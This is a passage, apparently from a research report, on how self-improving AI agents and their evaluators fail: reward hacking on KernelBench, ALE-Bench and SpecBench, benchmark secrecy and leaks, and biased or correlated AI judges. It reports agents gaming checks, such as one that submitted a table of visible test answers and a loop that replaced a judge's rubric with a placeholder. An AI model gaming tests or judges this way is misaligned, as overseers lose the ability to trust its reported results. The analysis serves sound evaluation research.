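The strongest evidence against the reassuring record comes from coding agents. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by researchers at Weco AI, gave agents up to 100 steps to improve a piece of code. Despite the title, the agents were improving other programs, not themselves. The full study, reprinted in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), used three models, each with and without prompts to review its own work for cheating. It counted a run as reward hacking if the result improved on the visible test but not on a hidden one.

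| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor | 10 contest problems, such as scheduling and packing |
| Visible test | Speed of the operation on its own | A limited set of test cases |
| Hidden test | Speed of training a whole model that uses the operation | The full set of test cases |
| Gain on the visible test only | 73.8% | 46.8% |

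The KernelBench rate mixes overfitting with a shift in what the test measures. Even without overfitting, a program may really be faster on its own but make no measurable difference to training that spends little time on that operation. ALE-Bench is closer to a test of overfitting because both sets of cases come from the same problem, but its rate is uncertain. With only ten problems, the rates for individual models without self-review ranged from 33% to 56%, with margins of up to 19 points. Counting runs also doesn't show how large the false gains were.

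On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some increase in this gap is unavoidable, because each extra step gives the agents another chance to find a visible gain. But if they had been making steady progress, real gains would have accumulated too. They seem to have found most of the real improvements early and mainly false ones later.

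Asking the agents to review their own work was unreliable. Reviews after 15% of steps cut the KernelBench rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps had no benefit. When the agents reviewed every apparent improvement, the rate fell to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Zhao and colleagues then studied larger programs with SpecBench, which has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The worst gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

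One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% and 43% respectively, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

Such tricks were rare. More often, the features worked individually but failed when combined, which is closer to unfinished work than to cheating. Zhao and colleagues still treat the whole gap as reward hacking, arguing that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests.

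Another result from the same task can help check that reading. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets of tests on a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and without SpecBench. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Nobody used either set of tests to build this compiler, so it can't have overfitted to them, and its gap of 14.5 points measures the difference between the two sets. The median gap for agents that worked from the visible tests was 55 points. Difficulty may therefore account for about a quarter of that gap, or more if weaker compilers lose more on hard tests, as weaker models did on CIFAR-10.

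A small gap doesn't prove that an agent behaved honestly, either. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into their code. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added very little.

### Whether the human record carries over to agents

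A later experiment from Weco AI shows that a long automated search can produce real gains. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that proposed 99 rewrites of its own code over eight days. Each rewritten agent worked on research tasks and could see only the public scores. The system kept a rewrite only if it improved the agent's results on hidden data.

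It accepted seven rewrites, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Because that score had guided the search, Srikanth and colleagues also ran the agents on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent beat the starting version on all four and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

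The agent from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, although the hidden score kept rising after step 47. That could be chance or the beginning of overfitting. One accepted rewrite also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was reasonable, but it shows that an agent's code could affect its own hidden score, so some of the rise may have come from better scoring rather than better research. The outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

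The agents also became less prone to false gains. On 38 kernel tests not used in selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, or from about 21 cases to 12. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that 99 rounds of selection made the agents more likely to reward hack.

Many attempts alone are therefore not enough to cause serious overfitting. How much freedom each attempt allows seems to matter more. An ImageNet researcher could not submit a table of answers and had to train a new network that resembled the old ones. An agent that can write any program has no such limit, and if it can also see the tests, it may write a program that just looks up the answers. Agents can also read the log of every failed attempt, whereas people mostly built on the successes.

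Similarity between candidates may still protect some loops from choosing a version that was only lucky. An agent that makes small edits to the current version will produce candidates that pass and fail mostly the same items, as the ImageNet models did. Nobody has measured this for self-improving agents, but a developer can do it from the records of any run by counting how often successive candidates get the same result on an item. If that agreement falls during a search, the choice can depend more on luck.

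The clearest difference is the size of the tests. The popular Kaggle contests had thousands or hundreds of thousands of items, while the coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues was tested on only 50. If the developer in the opening example had only 50 used tasks and 50 fresh ones, the standard error of the difference between the two gains would be about 13 points, so the check might well miss 20 points of false improvement added by the loop. With 10,000 items in each set, the standard error would be about one point.

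## Keeping tests secret and replacing them

An improvement loop uses up test items. Every score reveals a little about them, and any item that appears online may end up in a later model's training data. Someone therefore has to write new items, keep them secret while they are in use, and decide when to replace them.

### The life of a secret test

First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, published its third set of problems 12 days after first using them. Between 2 and 5 October, it gave the ten problems to five AI systems, each with 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers graded the anonymized solutions on 8 and 9 October. On 14 October, it published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs and the system logs.

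Most secret tests stay in use for much longer, so their items have more chances to leak. The organization that runs the test, often called the curator, holds the items for most of that time.

| Stage | Who holds the items | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The authors and the curator | An author adapts a problem that is already online |
| Checking | The curator and its reviewers | A wrong answer stays in the answer key |
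| Custody | The curator | A funder or employee gets a copy |
| Use | The curator and the company that hosts the model | The company stores the questions |
| Retirement | The curator | The test stays in use after its scores have lost their meaning |
| Publication | Everyone | Later models train on the items |

Test questions are hardest to keep secret during testing, because a company's model usually runs on the company's own servers and the questions have to be sent there. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, when Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, its set of unpublished mathematics problems, it used a hosting company other than DeepSeek for data security. So many requests failed that it scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems, which made the result less precise. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being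 tested.

A curator can decide in advance when to retire a test, such as on a fixed date, after a maximum number of scored submissions, when there is evidence of a leak, or when scores get close to the maximum. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of contamination. High scores are harder to interpret, because they can depend on how the test is run. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. But Buntz (2026), writing in *Research & Development World*, reports that the model scored only 62.7% when it ran in the benchmark's standard program, which is the same for every company. A rule that retires a test at 95% therefore has to specify the setup, because only the first of these scores would have retired ARC-AGI-3.

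### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. Its current testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, divides the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. The foundation tests companies' models on the semi-private set over the internet and requires the companies to retain no data. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, so it releases a new version about once a year.

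The foundation uses the private set to decide its contest, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the chance of a leak from this set near zero, because contestants submit self-contained systems and the tasks never leave the organizers' control. A company that won't hand over its model can't take part in a test like this. ARC Prize explains that in the 2025 contest, the running standings came from the semi-private set and the final result from the private one. Contestants had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

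AI companies can donate to the foundation, but donors get no access to the hidden sets. The foundation caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000. To limit adaptive overfitting, it also tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool.

The foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private sets to detect leaks. Under its policy, a narrowing gap is a warning that the semi-private tasks may have been exposed. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. In ARC-AGI-3 the semi-private tasks are easier, so a leak would widen the gap. The gap also closes when a system solves nearly everything in both sets, even if nothing has leaked.

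For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation accepts a new score only if the results on two sets of tasks are within three percentage points of each other. If each set had 100 tasks and a system could solve half of all such tasks, chance alone would produce a larger gap about 60% of the time. A submission may therefore fail this check even though its developers did nothing wrong.

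### Tests that rely on new items

A test can also be public if its items are newer than the model. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming-contest problems and records when each one appeared, so users can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. LiveBench, released the same year, planned to add and update questions every month. Both approaches avoid having to keep items secret for years, but they need a constant supply of new ones. They also depend on knowing when a model's training data ended, and in a loop that retrains the model, that date moves forward with every round. An agent with internet access can also look up a problem that its model never saw in training.

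DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, has 113 software tasks that people wrote from scratch. Epoch AI explains that nobody has added solutions to the software projects the tasks are based on, which limits the chance that a model has seen one in training. Programmers wrote each task's tests by hand to check what the software does, so a solution doesn't need to match a particular implementation. Writing tasks and tests this way takes more work than collecting old bug fixes and their existing tests.

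The tasks were new at launch, but they are not secret. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* tells users how to download them, including the tests and reference solutions, so anyone can check the tests for errors. The agent being scored works in a separate environment without access to these files, but a developer can still train on them, deliberately or by accident. The benchmark will become less trustworthy with each new generation of models unless Datacurve keeps writing new tasks.

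Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a public set of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026, so there was no answer to leak. If someone publishes a solution, Epoch AI can exclude that problem for models trained afterwards and compare all models on the rest. The set covers only part of mathematics, and a system that can't yet solve open problems would score zero.

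### Who paid for, owned and saw FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems to FrontierMath. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming the benchmark's main funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, and a new version of the benchmark's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

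In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that many contributors had not known about the funding and might not have wanted their work to help an AI company. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions, except that it would get only the problems for a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

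Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post, saying the organization had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming the funder, though Epoch AI wrote in a fuller account that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI maintained that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test, using a held-out set that was still in development.

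Several commenters on the post pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems would still let OpenAI use them to choose between experimental models. OpenAI could read most of the benchmark and query it without limit. Even if it didn't use this access to improve o3, nobody outside the company could confirm that.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. For future benchmarks, Epoch promised to keep ownership and give AI companies equitable access, for example by publishing the test or charging any company a fee to use it. It also promised to tell every contributor where the funding came from and to name the funders at release. These promises did not end OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

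The held-out problems now allow a partial check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest. The table shows the share of each group that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved.

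| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out part of Tier 4, solving 50% of it and 18% of the rest. These results give no clear sign that access raised OpenAI's scores, but they can't rule it out. With only 53 held-out solutions in the lower tiers, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The held-out part of Tier 4 may also be easier. Epoch AI could test this by comparing how a model from a company with access to neither group of problems scores on each.

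The case shows why paying for a test, owning it and seeing it need separate rules. OpenAI owned the 50 problems in the planned held-out set without seeing their solutions. Epoch AI could see everything but could not share it freely. ARC Prize's donors pay for a test that they neither own nor see. A developer can therefore fund a test of its own self-improving system without weakening the test, if the contract leaves ownership and access with someone else and lets the curator disclose the arrangement from the start.

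### Comparing scores across versions

When a test is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. ProofCouncil, an AI system built around an OpenAI model, solved nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third set, two more than in the second. The problems were different, so the system may have improved or the new set may have been easier.

Curators can deal with this by keeping some of the old test's items in the new one. Suppose last year's system scored 70% on the old test, and this year's system scores 70% on a new test with 100 items from the old one and 100 new, harder items.

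| | 100 common items | 100 new items | Whole new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | 70% | 47% (estimate) | 58% (estimate) |
| This year's system | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The two headline scores suggest no progress, but this year's system did ten points better on the items that both systems took. The estimates in the table show what last year's system would probably have scored on the new test. They come from the Rasch model, which statisticians use to compare exams. It assumes that the probability p of solving an item depends only on the difference between the system's ability and the item's difficulty:

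ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. For this year's system, it is 1.39 on the common items (80%) and 0.41 on the new ones (60%), so the new items are harder by 0.98. For last year's system, it is 0.85 on the common items (70%). Subtracting 0.98 gives −0.13, so last year's system would score about 47% on the new items. Its average on the new test would be about 58%, compared with 70% for this year's system, so the real gain is about 12 points. This calculation treats all the items in each group as equally difficult, whereas a full analysis would estimate each item's difficulty separately.

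The comparison depends on the common items. With 100 of them, the standard error of the ten-point gain could be as large as six points. They are also the oldest items in the new test and have had the most time to leak. If this year's system would have scored only 75% on them without having seen any in training, half the apparent gain on those items is false. The curator should guard them as closely as the rest and replace some in each version. If last year's system still runs, scoring it on the new items gives the missing figure directly.

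The Rasch model's assumption is a simplification, because one system may be better at geometry and another at algebra. The model can still describe real benchmarks fairly well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fitted it to 36,289 attempts by 68 systems on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, holding out a fifth of the data as a check. When one successful and one failed attempt from that fifth were compared, the model had given the successful one a higher probability of success about 85% of the time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many separate benchmarks into one scale, which is possible because many systems have been tested on more than one of them.

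### What secrecy hides from outsiders

FrontierMath also shows that a secret test can contain many errors. In May 2026, when the benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

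When the answer key is wrong, the evaluator marks correct answers wrong. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, 19 needed correction or removal. If a correct solution would have failed on all 19, a perfect system would have scored only 62%. In an improvement loop, such errors can also make the evaluator reject real improvements and reward versions of the system that make the same mistakes as the key. Epoch AI left 172 problems in the lower tiers unchanged, and these could be used to compare scores on the original and corrected tests.

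Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors. Epoch AI shows readers the full record of a model's attempts on only ten public problems. OpenAI had most of the solutions, but other companies and independent mathematicians could not check them. Errors can also persist in public tests. One of those ten public problems contained a mistake that Epoch AI corrected only in January 2026, and SWE-bench Verified was public the whole time that many of its tasks were flawed.

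A curator can also have a conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models on private tests. Such a company has a reason to favour its customers. It could also favour them by accident if the people who write the training answers have the same tastes as the people who grade the test.

To estimate the accidental effect, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the staff of two rival companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models on 805 questions. GPT-4o chose the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose it only 39.1% of the time. On the Elo scale, that model was seven points ahead when GPT-4o was the judge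 and 81 points behind when Claude was.

The choice of curator clearly affected the ranking. The experiment had no neutral judge, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each company's bias. Human graders may also agree more, or less, than these two language models did. Still, outsiders who see only the final ranking couldn't notice the problem. The researchers suggest that curators publish their financial ties to developers.

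### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Delayed publication lets outsiders check a test after its items have been used. First Proof's readers, for example, can check every problem and grade once the results are out. The drawback is that the published items must be replaced, which can be expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from the pay offered in job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, so it is probably too high for the 300 that OpenAI commissioned, but replacing even those every year would be expensive. A curator can spend less by publishing and replacing only part of the test each year.

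Auditing a random sample can find widespread errors without exposing the whole test. If 42% of the items are faulty, ten random items will include at least one faulty item more than 99% of the time. If only 5% are faulty, the auditor needs about 59 items for a 95% chance of including one. These figures assume the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. FrontierMath's original reviewers were experts and missed many errors, so auditors should solve each problem themselves before looking at the official answer. An independent academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods, but ARC Prize Foundation says the panel doesn't check every result.

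A cryptographic commitment prevents a curator from quietly changing the test after seeing the scores. Before the first run, the curator combines each item, its answer and its grading rule with a long random string, puts the result through a hash function, and publishes the short code it produces. Changing even one character would produce a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the item. Without the random string, an outsider could guess a short item and check the guess against the code.

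When the curator releases an item and its random string, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the item is the original. Because each item has its own code, the check also works on a sample of items. The auditor should choose the sample, since the curator could otherwise offer only its best items. The curator can still correct mistakes, but has to publish a new code and explain each change, so the curator can't secretly drop an item because a favoured model failed it.

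The audit is still necessary because a commitment doesn't show that the answers are right. It also doesn't show who has read the items. If Epoch AI had published such codes in November 2024, they would have matched even though OpenAI had a copy of the test. The curator therefore also has to publish a list of everyone with access to the problems or solutions, and update it whenever access changes.

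## Choosing AI judges that do not share the system's errors

Developers often use an AI judge for work without an answer key, such as a legal summary, because an improvement loop can produce more versions than people have time to grade. They should give the judge only the questions that an ordinary program can't answer. A program can run code, compare numbers and confirm that a document has all its required parts.

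Those simple checks should also be able to overrule the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one model rated codebases from 1 to 5 and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring code filled in a 3 for every codebase. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the change. Wahi now lets mechanical checks reject a change that an AI judge has approved, but never lets the judge overrule the checks.

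Mechanical checks can't detect when a judge is wrong about quality. Even an isolated judge can repeat the system's errors if it is the same model or was trained on the same data.

### Judges that grade their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that three models, when asked to choose between pairs of news summaries, tended to choose their own. This is called self-preference. When two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's, quality can't explain both preferences. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own work, the models that recognized it better also favoured it more. But the researchers collected no human ratings, so some of the preference could reflect real quality.

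Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Strong models' preference for their own answers was usually justified. In cases from a mathematics benchmark where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because the model was rarely wrong when the other answer was right.

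An improvement loop depends on the rare cases where a new version is right and the current one is wrong. A judge that shares the current version's errors would reject most of these corrections.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control.

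The effect disappeared in a repeat of the news-summary experiment. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average 49% chance of being better, compared with 67% for other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, had decided which summaries were inferior. Some larger models still showed a bias. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43%.

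The control shows that favouritism is a smaller problem than earlier studies suggested, but the wrong verdicts remain. If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, hiding who wrote the answer or switching to an equally weak judge won't help. The loop needs a judge that can solve the problem or has a trusted solution to compare the answer with.

### Models that train on their own grades

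Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both system and judge. They argued that the usual method, which trains a separate judge on human preferences and then freezes it, could hold back a system that keeps improving. They trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds on its own grades and reported that both its answers and its grading improved. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions.

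Later work suggests that the gains soon stop. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3-8B. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. The judge may not be the only cause of the drop. The researchers reused the same prompts in every round, and their own method, which used no such judge, also got worse in the third.

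*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) separates the effect of a feedback loop from the effect of using an AI judge. GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays using feedback from a judge that was also GPT-3.5. The judge's scores diverged from human scores, while an AI judge outside the loop stayed close to them. Divergence was more likely when the writer and the judge saw the same earlier drafts. A developer should therefore use one judge inside the loop and report the final result from another that has seen none of the loop's history.

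One proposed remedy, Meta-Rewarding, has the model grade its own answers and then review those grades. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the method was meant to prevent the reward hacking that occurs when the judge stops improving. But a model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake when it answers, grades the answer and reviews the grade.

### Judges that taught the system

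A judge can also favour another model that was trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

The score measures how much better a student does when judged by its own teacher than by the rival student's teacher. If each student has a 62% win rate with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score is about 24%. The table shows the results for one small model with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers.

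| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters for a loop in which each generation trains on the last one's outputs, because the advantage barely shrank after an extra generation. The advantage is not universal, though, since the score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers.

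The judges did no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82% of the time. The students had picked up their teachers' style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, prompting the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

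A developer who knows which models supplied the training data can choose a judge from another family. Few companies publish this information, so an outside evaluator would have to ask for it.

### Mistakes that capable models share

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. To measure this, researchers compare how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

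overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree in this way on 91%, the overlap is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement.

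In one study, nine AI judges graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models resemble good judges, but the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy (0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge). For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

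Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The researchers did not establish what causes this correlation.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Company names are a poor guide to which models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

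Faulty labels could explain some of the correlation among strong judges. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of two-way comparisons, and 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear about 91% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.4, even though their real mistakes are unrelated. This concern is realistic because RewardBench 2, which supplied many of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, took some of its labels from AI models, as Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

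### Why a panel can mislead

A panel of judges is more reliable than one judge if their errors are independent. Suppose n judges have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

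Five judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. However many judges the developer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same model. For one small model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

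Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Errors were only slightly more similar within a model family than across families, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families. On this task and two related ones, the panel never clearly beat its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

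Agreement among judges is a danger for an acceptance gate because it looks like stronger evidence than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better when every vote was counted separately, but not when each test item was counted once. A gate that requires statistical significance should therefore calculate it from the number of items, not votes.

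A panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three leading judges had an effective number of 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11, including five small open models, had an effective number of 3.8 but was right only 91.5% of the time. On another dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%, so a developer has to test the panel on the task it will judge.

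### A procedure for choosing a judge

The developer first needs an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. The examples should be outputs of the system itself, including many with errors that are hard to spot. Overall accuracy on the anchor is not enough to choose a judge. If people have labelled 300 of the system's answers as correct and 100 as wrong, a judge that approves every answer is 75% accurate but catches none of the errors.

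| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 290 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 22 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 90.5% |

Judge A is more accurate than Judge B, but it accepts nearly three times as many of the system's mistakes. Judge B is usually the better choice for a self-improvement loop, because wrong acceptances tend to do more harm there than wrong rejections. The developer can also have each judge attempt the tasks, to see whether it makes the same mistakes as the system.

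The final result should come from a judge that the loop has never used and whose mistakes overlap as little as possible with those of both the system and the first judge. Choosing another company's model avoids most of the preference leakage but may not avoid shared mistakes, so the developer should measure the overlap on the anchor.

When the judges disagree, a person should decide. In Kohli's experiment, having people review every item without a unanimous verdict would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. But people would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items, many of which Kohli had chosen because people disagreed about them. The remaining mistakes were unanimous, so people should also check a random sample of the items on which the judges agree. When judges accept a factual claim but the risk of shared error is high, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the claim against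 source documents.

### What human labels cost

Hossain and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled examples, which is enough to estimate accuracy roughly. But a judge that is 92% accurate makes about eight mistakes on 100 items, too few to show which mistakes it shares. Even with 400 items, the 95% interval for the correlation between the three leading judges ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

If two experts each label 400 items at ten minutes per item, the work takes about 133 hours and costs about $13,000 at $100 an hour. That is nearly twice what Robeyns and colleagues spent on all 15 rounds of their self-improving coding agent. AI judges can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the system it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut that number by more than half. An improving system may become as capable as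 its judge even if the judge started out stronger.

Expert scoring is expensive, so developers compromise by having AI do some of it. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 codebases in Wahi's benchmark. A model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the benchmark measured agreement with another AI judge. Wahi says the alternative was no benchmark.

People also share some of their mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which is better than the AI panel. Many items had no clear answer, since at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. For such items, the developer should record how the annotators split instead of assigning a single label.

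Labels can also be corrupted after people write them. In one of Wahi's loops, the software that loaded the labels reversed some reviewers' decisions, and the optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match the reversed labels. When several accurate judges contradict a label, someone who hasn't seen their verdicts should label the item again before the developer counts the disagreement as a mistake the judges share.

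## Updating an evaluator that learns alongside the system

An evaluator that worked well on last month's outputs may do badly on next month's. As a system improves, its obvious mistakes disappear, and the developer's labelled examples may barely cover the ones that remain. Co-evolution addresses this by improving the system and its evaluator in response to each other. This process changes its own standard of success, so something outside it has to stay fixed.

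### Why let the evaluator learn

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for an AI system that writes scientific papers. In one run, the AI reviewer that scored the papers stayed the same throughout. By the end, it accepted all 75 papers in the set that guided the search. The writer may still have been improving, but its score could not rise any further.

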